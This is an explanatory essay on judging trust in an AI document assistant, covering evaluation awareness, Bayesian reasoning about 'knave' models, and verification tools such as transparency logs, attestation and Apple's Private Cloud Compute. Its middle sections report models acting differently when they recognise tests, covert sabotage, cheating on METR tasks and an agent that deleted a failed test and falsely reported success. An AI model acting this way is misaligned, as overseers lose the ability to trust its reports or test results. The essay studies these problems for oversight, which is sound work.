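The comparison with drugs is also weaker when the model changes, because lithium is the same substance in every bottle. Regulators accept a drug's record as evidence for a generic copy if the copy delivers the same substance to the blood at nearly the same rate. No comparable measurement shows that two versions of a language model will handle a confidential document the same way.

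Choosing a reference class is even harder when some documents are hostile. An outsider who hides an instruction in a contract will look for the kind of document on which the assistant does worst, whereas patients don't select themselves to make a drug fail. The firm's average over ordinary documents doesn't apply to that contract, even if the average covers two million documents.

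## Track records of systems that can tell they are watched

A hostile document makes the assistant's track record a less reliable guide because an outsider chooses when the assistant fails. The record can also mislead if the observed party chooses when to fail, by behaving well whenever someone might be looking. Hume described such a person in 1751, at the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He keeps his promises and has a good reputation, but cheats when he would gain a lot and nobody would find out.

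Someone who plans to cheat when a good opportunity comes has the same record as an honest person until it does. For example, the volunteer who planted a back door in the free compression program xz in 2024 had spent more than two years improving it.

Hume admitted that he had no argument likely to satisfy someone who found the knave's reasoning attractive. He answered that honest people care more about a clear conscience than about profit. He also thought that knaves tend to get caught, because they mean to cheat rarely and in secret but then give in to some temptation and lose their reputation for good. The value of a track record depends heavily on whether he was right about how often knaves slip.

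### Why a knave may behave well for years

Two economics papers from 1982 worked out when imitation is profitable. They started with a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. The chain can start a price war or share the market, and in any single town sharing costs it less. If everyone knows this, nobody believes its threats of a price war. The chain has no reason to fight in the last town, because there are no later competitors to deter, so it has no reason to fight in the town before that, and so on back to the first.

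Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that competitors slightly suspect the chain of preferring price wars. Even a chain that does not prefer them then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because each fight sustains the suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that a price war against early competitors can be rational even if the war itself loses money, because the resulting reputation deters others.

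The same reasoning applies to a reputation for honesty. A dishonest vendor will imitate an honest one as long as the business it would lose is worth more than it could gain from a single betrayal. Suppose the vendor makes $200,000 a year from the law firm and could sell the merger papers for $1 million. With ten years left on the contract, a sale that the firm discovers would cost the vendor $2 million in lost business, so it keeps the papers secret. With four years left, it would lose only $800,000, so it sells. If the firm would discover only half of such sales, the vendor breaks even with ten years left and profits from selling after that.

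In Kreps and Wilson's model, an observer learns nothing from the early record, because genuine parties and imitators act alike while the end is far off. Nearer the end, imitators sometimes stop imitating, so a party that still acts the same way is more likely to be genuine. A vendor that has turned down a real offer of $1 million has therefore given the firm better evidence than one that has gone a thousand days without an offer.

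These models describe parties that weigh their future, which a language model may not do. But a machine's track record can mislead in the same way even if the machine has no motive. Volkswagen wanted its diesel cars to pass the official emissions test, so it sold them with software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The cars had excellent test records, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

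### How often a knave would slip

Suppose the firm starts with a 10 per cent chance that its assistant is a knave, which leaks when nobody is watching, and a 90 per cent chance that it never leaks. Testers then watch it handle 300 documents and see no leak. If a knave always behaves well under observation, both kinds of assistant were certain to produce this record. Under Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how far evidence should change a probability, the chance of a knave is therefore still 10 per cent. Watching the assistant handle 300 million documents without a leak would not change it either.

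Suppose a knave slips on 1 per cent of the documents it handles under observation. Its chance of getting through 300 without a slip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Of every 1,000 assistants, 100 would be knaves, and about five of them would still have a clean record, along with all 900 honest assistants. The chance that an assistant with a clean record is a knave therefore falls to 4.9 ÷ 904.9, or about 0.5 per cent.

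| How often a knave slips under observation | Chance of a knave after 300 clean documents | After 3,000 | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% | 7.6% | 0.55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6% | 0.55% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.54% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If knaves slip one tenth as often, the firm needs a clean record ten times as long for the same evidence. The firm can count its documents but can only guess how often a knave would slip, and a clean record of any length is no evidence against a knave that never slips. If the firm thinks that half of all knaves slip 1 per cent of the time and the other half never do, even an endless clean record can't bring the chance that the assistant is a knave below about 5.3 per cent. The rule of three still bounds the leak rate, but only for documents that the assistant handles under observation.

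A tester therefore gains more from making a knave more likely to slip than from adding more documents of the same kind. The calculation also gives developers a reason to be careful with training, because training a model until its visible slips disappear may have fixed the problem or may have moved the model up to the first row of the table.

### What AI models do when they recognise a test

Evaluation awareness here means only that a model's written reasoning or internal state marks its situation as a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models were asked to judge whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. All of the models guessed "test" too often. Because the models were asked to make this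 judgment, the study doesn't measure how often they recognize a test unprompted.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 and o4-mini to cite and apply written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work. Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the share of runs with covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

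The models also mentioned being in a test more often, with the share of samples rising from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. If both sets of percentages describe the same samples, these mentions can't explain most of o3's improvement. Even if every sample in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, its rate of covert actions would have been 4.9 per cent, far below the original 13. The same assumption gives o4-mini a rate of 5.8 per cent, against an original 8.7, so awareness of being tested could explain most of its improvement. Neither calculation includes cases where the models recognised a test without writing that down.

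The researchers also altered o3's reasoning to see how awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it reduced it. The test results therefore made o3 look somewhat better than it was. In a separate, experimental training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. Although this was a single run, it shows that the awareness can grow without anyone training a model to behave well in tests.

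Later figures from Anthropic, which also examines its models' internal states, suggest that models mention only a small part of their test awareness in writing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5 per cent of conversation turns, the model's internal state pointed to a test but the text did not mention one. The text mentioned a test in only 1.1 per cent of turns. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

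The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's choices. This omission is serious because the 43 per cent figure counts both a model that recognises a test and answers more carefully and one that recognises it and hides something.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that put Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them with a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt included a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The older model behaved worse,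 but its behaviour when told about the test was a much better guide to its behaviour when not told. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

The result is a reason to be cautious about league tables. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan on how often models chase a score instead of doing the task. They range from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent. A reader can't tell how far a low figure would carry over to ordinary work without knowing how each model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

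Sensitivity to observation also varies widely between models. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment with ten models, most of them older or smaller than the leading ones. Researchers gave each model everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and told it either that someone might monitor its answers or that nobody would. The gap in rule-following between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

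### Recognising a test is not the same as deceiving

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, so a bad test result is not always reliable either. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared whether six OpenAI models, working as coding agents, respected warnings in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

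Success depended on the purpose that the models attributed to the test. Attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem right. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, stating that the situation was a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct or the incorrect purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than the effect of the stated purpose.

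A student who recognises an exam question as artificial and answers it honestly has not deceived anyone. Deception requires an aim to create a false belief, and a model that misreads the purpose of a test need not have that aim. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* makes a similar distinction for Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries, a difference that counting both as "awareness" would hide.

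Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on ethical tests that involved no grading or hacking. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do. Someone who saw only the graded tasks would have overestimated how badly the model behaved in ordinary use.

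Any difference between how the assistant behaves when tested and when not weakens its track record, but the law firm needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the assistant misunderstood the test, a clearer test should give a better measurement. If it behaves well only when it knows it is being tested, it would pass the clearer test too, and the firm still wouldn't know how it behaves the rest of the time.

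### When cheating counts as failure

Sometimes people can't compute a track record until they decide what counts as a failure. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

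| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| by discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a hypothetical model solves four tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three, its success rate is 40 per cent when cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent when the tester discards those attempts, and 70 per cent when cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure suits a user who wants the work done as asked, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting it as success may overstate that ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the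 most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard the figure from any of the three rules as a robust measurement.

The law firm has to make similar decisions. If the assistant is required to run a confidentiality check on each memo but marks the check as passed without running it, no document has leaked. This is a success in a record that counts only leaks, although the firm would want to know about the skipped check.

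METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In terms of the Bayesian example, visible faults suggest that a knave would slip up. But a model that had really improved would also show fewer faults, so developers need evidence that distinguishes improvement from evasion.

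### Real use, realistic tests and the model's internals

One response is to observe the model at work. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, Infobae reports, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases but only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. Real work also presents opportunities to misbehave that no tester thought of. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2 per cent and of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

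Observation of this kind can find a leak only after it has happened, and it misses misconduct that the observers don't recognise. Models are also observed in real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may have a better understanding of how people monitor them than researchers believe.

Another response is to make tests resemble use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes having a new model continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, before its release. Because these cases come from ordinary work, they are more representative than invented ones and contain fewer signs of a test. Running last year's memos through a new version of the assistant is a simple form of this method.

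OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses how a test's realism can fade. In Infobae's summary, the company warns that a setting which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. For instance, simulated tools can give inconsistent answers even when the conversation is genuine. A model may also believe that a test is real and still act differently at work. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this a mismatch between evaluation and deployment, and it arises whenever a test leaves out something that matters in the real job. A test built from last year's memos, for example, won't include a kind of attack that nobody had tried yet.

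Testers can also search actively for failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to do this, and Infobae reports that they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have exposed a knave, which researchers can check by training a knave themselves. Apollo and OpenAI trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then gave it the training against covert actions. Afterwards the model mostly followed the rules, but further adversarial testing still found cases in which it broke them to pursue the goal. Researchers can use experiments like this to estimate the missing number in the Bayesian calculation, the rate at which a knave slips. The estimate may be too high, because a planted flaw could be easier to expose than one that arose unnoticed in training.

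The remaining source of evidence is the model's internal state. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss awareness of being tested that the model acts on but doesn't put into words. Researchers can look for this awareness in the model's internal activity, and can reduce the activity associated with it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that doing so modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests.

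Anthropic offers two readings of that result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its test results suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use, and damping the activity removed a useful safeguard. The intervention also seems to have reduced written awareness more than unwritten awareness, so unchanged conduct afterwards doesn't prove that awareness had no effect. For most commercial models, only the developer and evaluators it has admitted have the access to the model's internals needed to run the experiment, so the law firm would again have to rely on someone else's report of the result.

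## How public verification works

A law firm that can't examine a model's internals has to trust whoever does. The firm can more easily check the software around the model. If the vendor's machine has suitable hardware, the firm's own computer can check which program that machine is running before sending it a document.

### Disclosure, inspection and public verifiability

People use "transparency" to mean three things. In disclosure, the operator tells outsiders what it does, such as by stating in a privacy policy that it keeps no copies of clients' documents. In inspection, chosen outsiders look for themselves, as when a vendor lets an auditor read its code for a week. In public verifiability, anyone can check the operator's claims, and cheating leaves evidence.

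Suppose the vendor secretly starts keeping copies. A firm that has only the privacy policy would see no change. An auditor might notice, but only if the copying began before her visit and the vendor showed her the right machines. Under public verifiability, the vendor would have to publish a record of the altered program, or its clients' computers would reject it.

The vendor may also break its promise by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first account of its private AI service, gives the example of a new software version that adds routine logging and so records sensitive data. Outside researchers generally could not detect this in an ordinary cloud service.

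Like most people, the partners of a law firm can't read a compiled program. But they can hire an expert of their choice or rely on findings that a stranger has published, and the vendor can't arrange for the expert to be lenient. Inspection has a different advantage, which is that an auditor bound to secrecy can examine things a vendor could hardly publish, such as staff records or the locks on the server room.

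To let anyone check which program handles a document, the vendor has to give each program a short, unique name and publish a list of these names. It also has to link each name to code that people can study, and each running machine to one of the names.

### A fingerprint for a program

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Its digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Everyone who hashes the same file with SHA-256 gets the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

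A dishonest vendor could use such a pair to publish a harmless program and run a harmful one. The best known general method for finding a pair needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take more than ten million years at a trillion trillion attempts a second.

A digest identifies an exact sequence of characters, so everyone has to agree on what goes into it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found a small flaw in one digest when they reviewed Google's private AI service for the security company NCC Group. Google's instructions identified a set of signing keys by joining three fields with spaces and hashing the result, so a field containing "alice bob" followed by one containing "charlie" gave the same digest as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". The reviewers expected little harm from this but recommended rules for what each field may contain.

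### A list that nobody can quietly rewrite

A vendor that posts its digests on a web page can later change them. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but outsiders can detect any other change. Most of these logs use a data structure called a Merkle tree.

Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each entry to get a digest, joins the eight digests in pairs, and hashes each pair to get four new digests. The operator repeats this step to get two digests and then one, called the root. If anyone alters an entry, its digest changes, and so does every digest above it, including the root. Someone who has kept only the root can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

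The tree also allows a short inclusion proof, which shows that the log contains a particular entry. For the third of the eight entries, the operator supplies the digest for entry 4, the digest covering entries 1 and 2, and the digest covering entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3 herself and combines the result with each of these digests in turn. If the final result matches the root, the entry is in the log, because the operator has no practical way to invent digests that would produce a match.

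Each additional digest doubles the size of the log that a proof can handle. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 digests are enough to show that an entry is in a log of a million entries. They take up 640 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of plain English text. A proof for a log of a billion entries would need 30 digests.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the law firm recorded the root when the log had four entries and checks again when it has eight. The operator supplies the digest that covers entries 5 to 8, and the firm combines it with the old root. The result matches the new root only if the first four entries are still the same. Other log sizes can need a few more digests, but the proof stays short even for large logs.

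Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing one of them only to the law firm, because each log would pass every test on its own. The firm can detect this by comparing roots with other users. The operator signs each root, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that it cheated. Some logs have independent witnesses countersign every root for this reason.

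A log's operator doesn't have to judge the entries, so a vendor can log a malicious program as easily as a legitimate one. But doing so leaves a lasting record that the program's victims can find.

### From readable code to a running machine

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that the computer runs. An outsider who has both might check the binary by compiling the source and comparing the digests of the two binaries. The digests often differ even when everyone is honest, because the tools may add the date, folder names or a list of files in arbitrary order. Reproducible builds remove such differences, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary.

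The attack on the compression program xz shows why it is worth comparing released software with its public source code. The attacker put one script in the release archive, which distributors used to build the program, but left it out of the public repository, where people read the code. A build from the repository would have contained no working back door, so comparing it with a build from the archive could have exposed the attack.

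The remaining task is to find out what software a machine in someone else's building is running. The Trusted Computing Group, a standards body, explains how to do this in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The device has its own pair of keys and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for them. It signs statements with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. When the machine starts, its hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it, that software hashes the next piece, and so on. An attestation is a signed statement of these hashes.

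A dishonest operator could record a genuine attestation and replay it from another machine. A checker can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the machine has to include in its attestation. The attestation should also contain a public encryption key whose matching private key stays inside the machine. In the Google servers that Anderson and colleagues examined, the attestation includes such a key, so a sender knows that only the attested software can open messages encrypted with that key.

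Ideally, the machine would process the document without access to its contents. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, and multi-party computation splits a task among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. According to Anderson and colleagues, these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. For the foreseeable future, the machine has to process the document in plain form, and the sender has to trust whoever built the machine.

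### Certificate Transparency

Public logs proved their value on website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, stating that an encryption key belongs to the bank's address. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and in 2011 any of them could issue one for almost any address without the owner finding out.

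In July 2011, a hacker who had broken into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered addresses under google.com. Someone used it to intercept Gmail users' connections in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in within weeks but didn't tell the public. The fraud became public at the end of August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which happened to have its own list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

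Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became an experimental internet standard in 2013. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs built on Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually a day. Chrome has required such promises for new certificates since 2018. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but Chrome will reject it unless it comes with signed promises from at least two logs.

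The browser's check is instant and needs no judgement, because the browser only looks for valid promises that the certificate will be logged. Programs called monitors do the slower work of copying the logs and searching them for particular addresses. They alert a bank when they find a certificate for its site that it didn't request.

In September 2015, Google discovered from the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec called them tests and at first reported 23 improper certificates. Further searches turned up 164 more for other companies' addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. A researcher found more in the logs in January 2017. Browser makers gradually stopped accepting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

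The logs are less useful when nobody reads them properly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, without the company's permission. Nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare, which runs both a log and a monitoring service, admitted that its own monitoring had missed the certificates.

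### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute on 10 June 2024 as a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its log contains digests of the programs that run on Apple's servers. In the blog post *Private Cloud Compute*, Willison (2024) likens this log to those of Certificate Transparency.

Apple can't use the end-to-end encryption that protects its text messages, because the model has to read a request in order to answer it. It set five core requirements for the servers instead:

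| Requirement | What it demands | One way Apple tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards | The server discards its storage keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the protections, and they don't depend on outside components | The machines that distribute requests have no keys to read them |
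| No privileged runtime access | Staff can't get round the protections, even during an outage | The server has no remote login and no general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without a broad attack on the system | Another company's relay hides the user's network address |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check the protections, and confirm that the software they studied is the software in use | Apple publishes its software and logs the digests |

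The first four requirements describe an isolated system, while the fifth allows outsiders to find out whether the isolation exists. Suppose someone asks her iPhone to summarise a contract that is too long for the phone's own model:

1. Apple has already entered the digests of the server software in a public log that it can only add to. It promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if a newer version replaces it.
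2. When a server starts, its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and produces an attestation that ties the digests of this code to the server's public key.
3. The phone asks for available servers and receives a short list. It checks each server's certificate and compares the attested digests with the log.
4. The phone encrypts the contract so that only servers that pass both checks can open it. If none passes, it sends nothing. The server deletes the contract once it has answered.

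If Apple ran a program it hadn't logged, phones would not use it. Apple could instead log a harmful program. Phones would accept it, because they check only that it is in the log, and researchers might wait up to 90 days for a copy. But Apple could not then publish a harmless substitute, because the digests wouldn't match, and if it published nothing, researchers would see a log entry without matching software. The prospect of later exposure is a good deterrent for a company with Apple's reputation, but it is less comforting to the owner of the merger papers, since the merger may be public within 90 days anyway.

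An attacker might also tamper with a few servers and steer one person's requests to them, so that researchers who tested the others would find nothing wrong. Apple makes this difficult by hiding the user's identity from the machine that picks the servers, and by having the phone encrypt each request for only a few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 servers and 50 of them can read each request. One compromised server could then read at most 0.5 per cent of requests. To have an even chance of reading a particular request, the attacker would need to control about 140 servers, which somebody is more likely to notice.

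The phone that makes the comparison also runs Apple's software, so a user depends on researchers to examine the phone's part of the system as well as the server's.

### What researchers and auditors can see

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes a virtual research environment that lets anyone with a sufficiently recent Mac run the server software on a simulated server, which includes a simulated security chip. The tools let them check that the log is consistent, download each release, try it with demonstration models, and alter the software to see what happens.

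Apple has also published the source code of some important components, under a licence that limits its use. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, the phone program that enforces the comparison with the log, and the filter that controls which log messages may leave a server. Researchers get only the binaries for other components, so they can't rebuild a whole release from source. They have to read the machine code for those components, which is slow, but it is the code the servers run.

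Researchers also need a reason to examine the service, so Apple pays them for flaws they find. In 2024, the maximum rewards ranged from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any privileges. Apple offered up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher received $150,000 for a flaw in the service, so at least one capable person outside Apple has examined it closely.

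Outsiders still cannot easily check whether the servers Apple certifies report their software accurately. The phone accepts a server's attestation because Apple has given that server a certificate. If Apple certified a server that falsely reported running a logged program, the log would not reveal the fraud. Apple's precautions include high-resolution images of each server's components, a tamper switch and an outside observer.

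Apple therefore commissioned an independent examination by the accounting firm EY of how it prepares and certifies servers. EY concluded that the controls worked between May 2025 and April 2026. Before a server receives a certificate, it must pass five checks, and people from three Apple teams must take part. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services, and did not assess physical security at the data centres that three other companies run. It also bars most readers from relying on its report. The examination adds evidence about a step that researchers can't observe, but Apple chose the firm that carried it out.

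### The move into Google's data centres

Until 2026, the service ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published that June, confirms that some of the most demanding requests will run in Google's data centres, on Intel and Nvidia processors with Google's Titan security chip. Apple says the five requirements are unchanged and its devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved.

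The trusted computing base is larger and now involves more companies. Apple counts everything from the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) to the applications as part of it. But involving several companies also makes attestations harder to forge. For components that could leak data if compromised, the attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat at least two vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a secretly added machine would either be missing from the ledger or leave a trace there.

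Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the layer beneath Apple's programs, so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple promised public research tools and access to live servers in a research mode. It also said that the new arrangement would reach its full protections gradually over the summer. The EY examination ended in April, so it does not cover the new arrangement.

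### Google's and WhatsApp's services

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises, much as Apple does, that nobody but the user, not even Google, can access the data. But Google's phone performs different checks from Apple's. It encrypts its request with a public key it holds, so that only servers with access to the matching private key can read it. An internal Google system, Borg Prime, examines the servers' attestations and determines which servers get that access.

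Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google itself could still expose their data, for instance by having Borg Prime authorise an altered server. They consider some power of this kind unavoidable because Google builds the chips. The same argument applies to Apple, whose service runs on its own chips. But to expose data without leaving a public record, Apple would have to subvert its hardware or its certificates, while Google could use a false authorisation inside its own network.

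Google publishes the digest of each server program before running the program. Outsiders can use the digests to see that a program has changed, but they can't learn what it does without a copy. In November 2025, only Google and auditors it had approved could check whether someone had compromised the system. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in later releases.

Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the NCC Group review, which had the usual limits of inspection. For example, the consultants had no access of their own, so to check that a crashing program left no copy of its memory behind, they watched over a shared screen as Google staff crashed it.

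The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) mentions a similar Meta service, Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses for tasks such as summarising messages. In the design Meta published in 2025, the phone itself checks the server's attestation against a ledger of approved software, as in Apple's system. A separate company keeps the ledger, so Meta couldn't show one user a false version without that company's help. How much outsiders can learn about the listed programs depends on what Meta releases to researchers.

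### What a successful check would prove about the assistant

The vendor of the document assistant could build its service along Apple's lines. It would publish each version of the program, enter the digest in a log, and run the program on hardware that produces attestations. Before sending the merger papers, the firm's computer would check the server's certificate, its attestation and the inclusion proof. Call the program's digest D. If every check succeeds, the firm has good grounds for this sentence:

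> A machine can open this document only if certified hardware has identified that machine as running the program with digest D. The public log lists D.

The second half relies on mathematics, though the operator could still be showing the firm a different log from the one others see. The first half also relies on the hardware, which attackers have sometimes defeated, and on whoever issued the hardware's certificate.

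Even a firm that never reads the program can use the sentence to identify which version handled each document, so the vendor can't install a new one overnight without the firm's computer detecting it. An expert who does read the program can look for code that stores the documents or sends them elsewhere. But the sentence doesn't establish that the assistant never leaks a document. That would require showing that the program with digest D keeps documents secret, and the program includes a language model whose behaviour nobody can determine just by reading its code.

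## What public verification leaves unproved

If all its checks succeed, the firm knows that the program reading its documents has digest D. To conclude that the documents are safe, it must also rely on the tools that built the program, the people who wrote it, the makers of the chips, and whatever anyone knows about the language model inside the program. Some of these are much easier to check than others.

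### A compiler with a hidden trick

An expert who reads program D's source code learns what the binary does only if the compiler translated the source faithfully. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a compiler built to mistranslate programs without leaving a trace in any source code.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the old compiler to build the new one. Thompson changed his compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he made a second change that made the compiler put both changes back whenever it compiled its own source. He built this version once and then deleted both changes from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login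 program then showed no sign of the changes, but each new compiler still contained them.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. The security researcher David A. Wheeler disagreed, and developed a test called diverse double-compiling. He explains it on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its published source, and T is a compiler that somebody else wrote:

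1. The checker compiles S with T and gets a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as S describes.
2. The checker compiles S again, this time with B, and gets C.
3. The checker compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A contains no hidden code and came from compiling S with itself, then A and C both come from compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S describes, so they should be identical. If A contains Thompson's trick, C won't, and the two will differ. The test requires a compiler that gives the same output every time. If a different compiler originally produced A, the checker compiles that compiler's source with T in the first step.

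A match proves that S accurately describes A, provided that T contains no trick aimed at this particular test. T can have other faults, and the checker can choose T after the attack or even write it. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two compilers without knowing which one the checker will use as the second. Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. The makers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, later got identical binaries on three versions of Linux. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share many components.

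A match between a compiler's binary and its source doesn't prove that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler's example is a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which by default added code for collecting usage data to the programs it built. If a compiler's source openly does this, the binary will still match. The checker then has to find the unwanted feature by reading the source, an ordinary task for a programmer.

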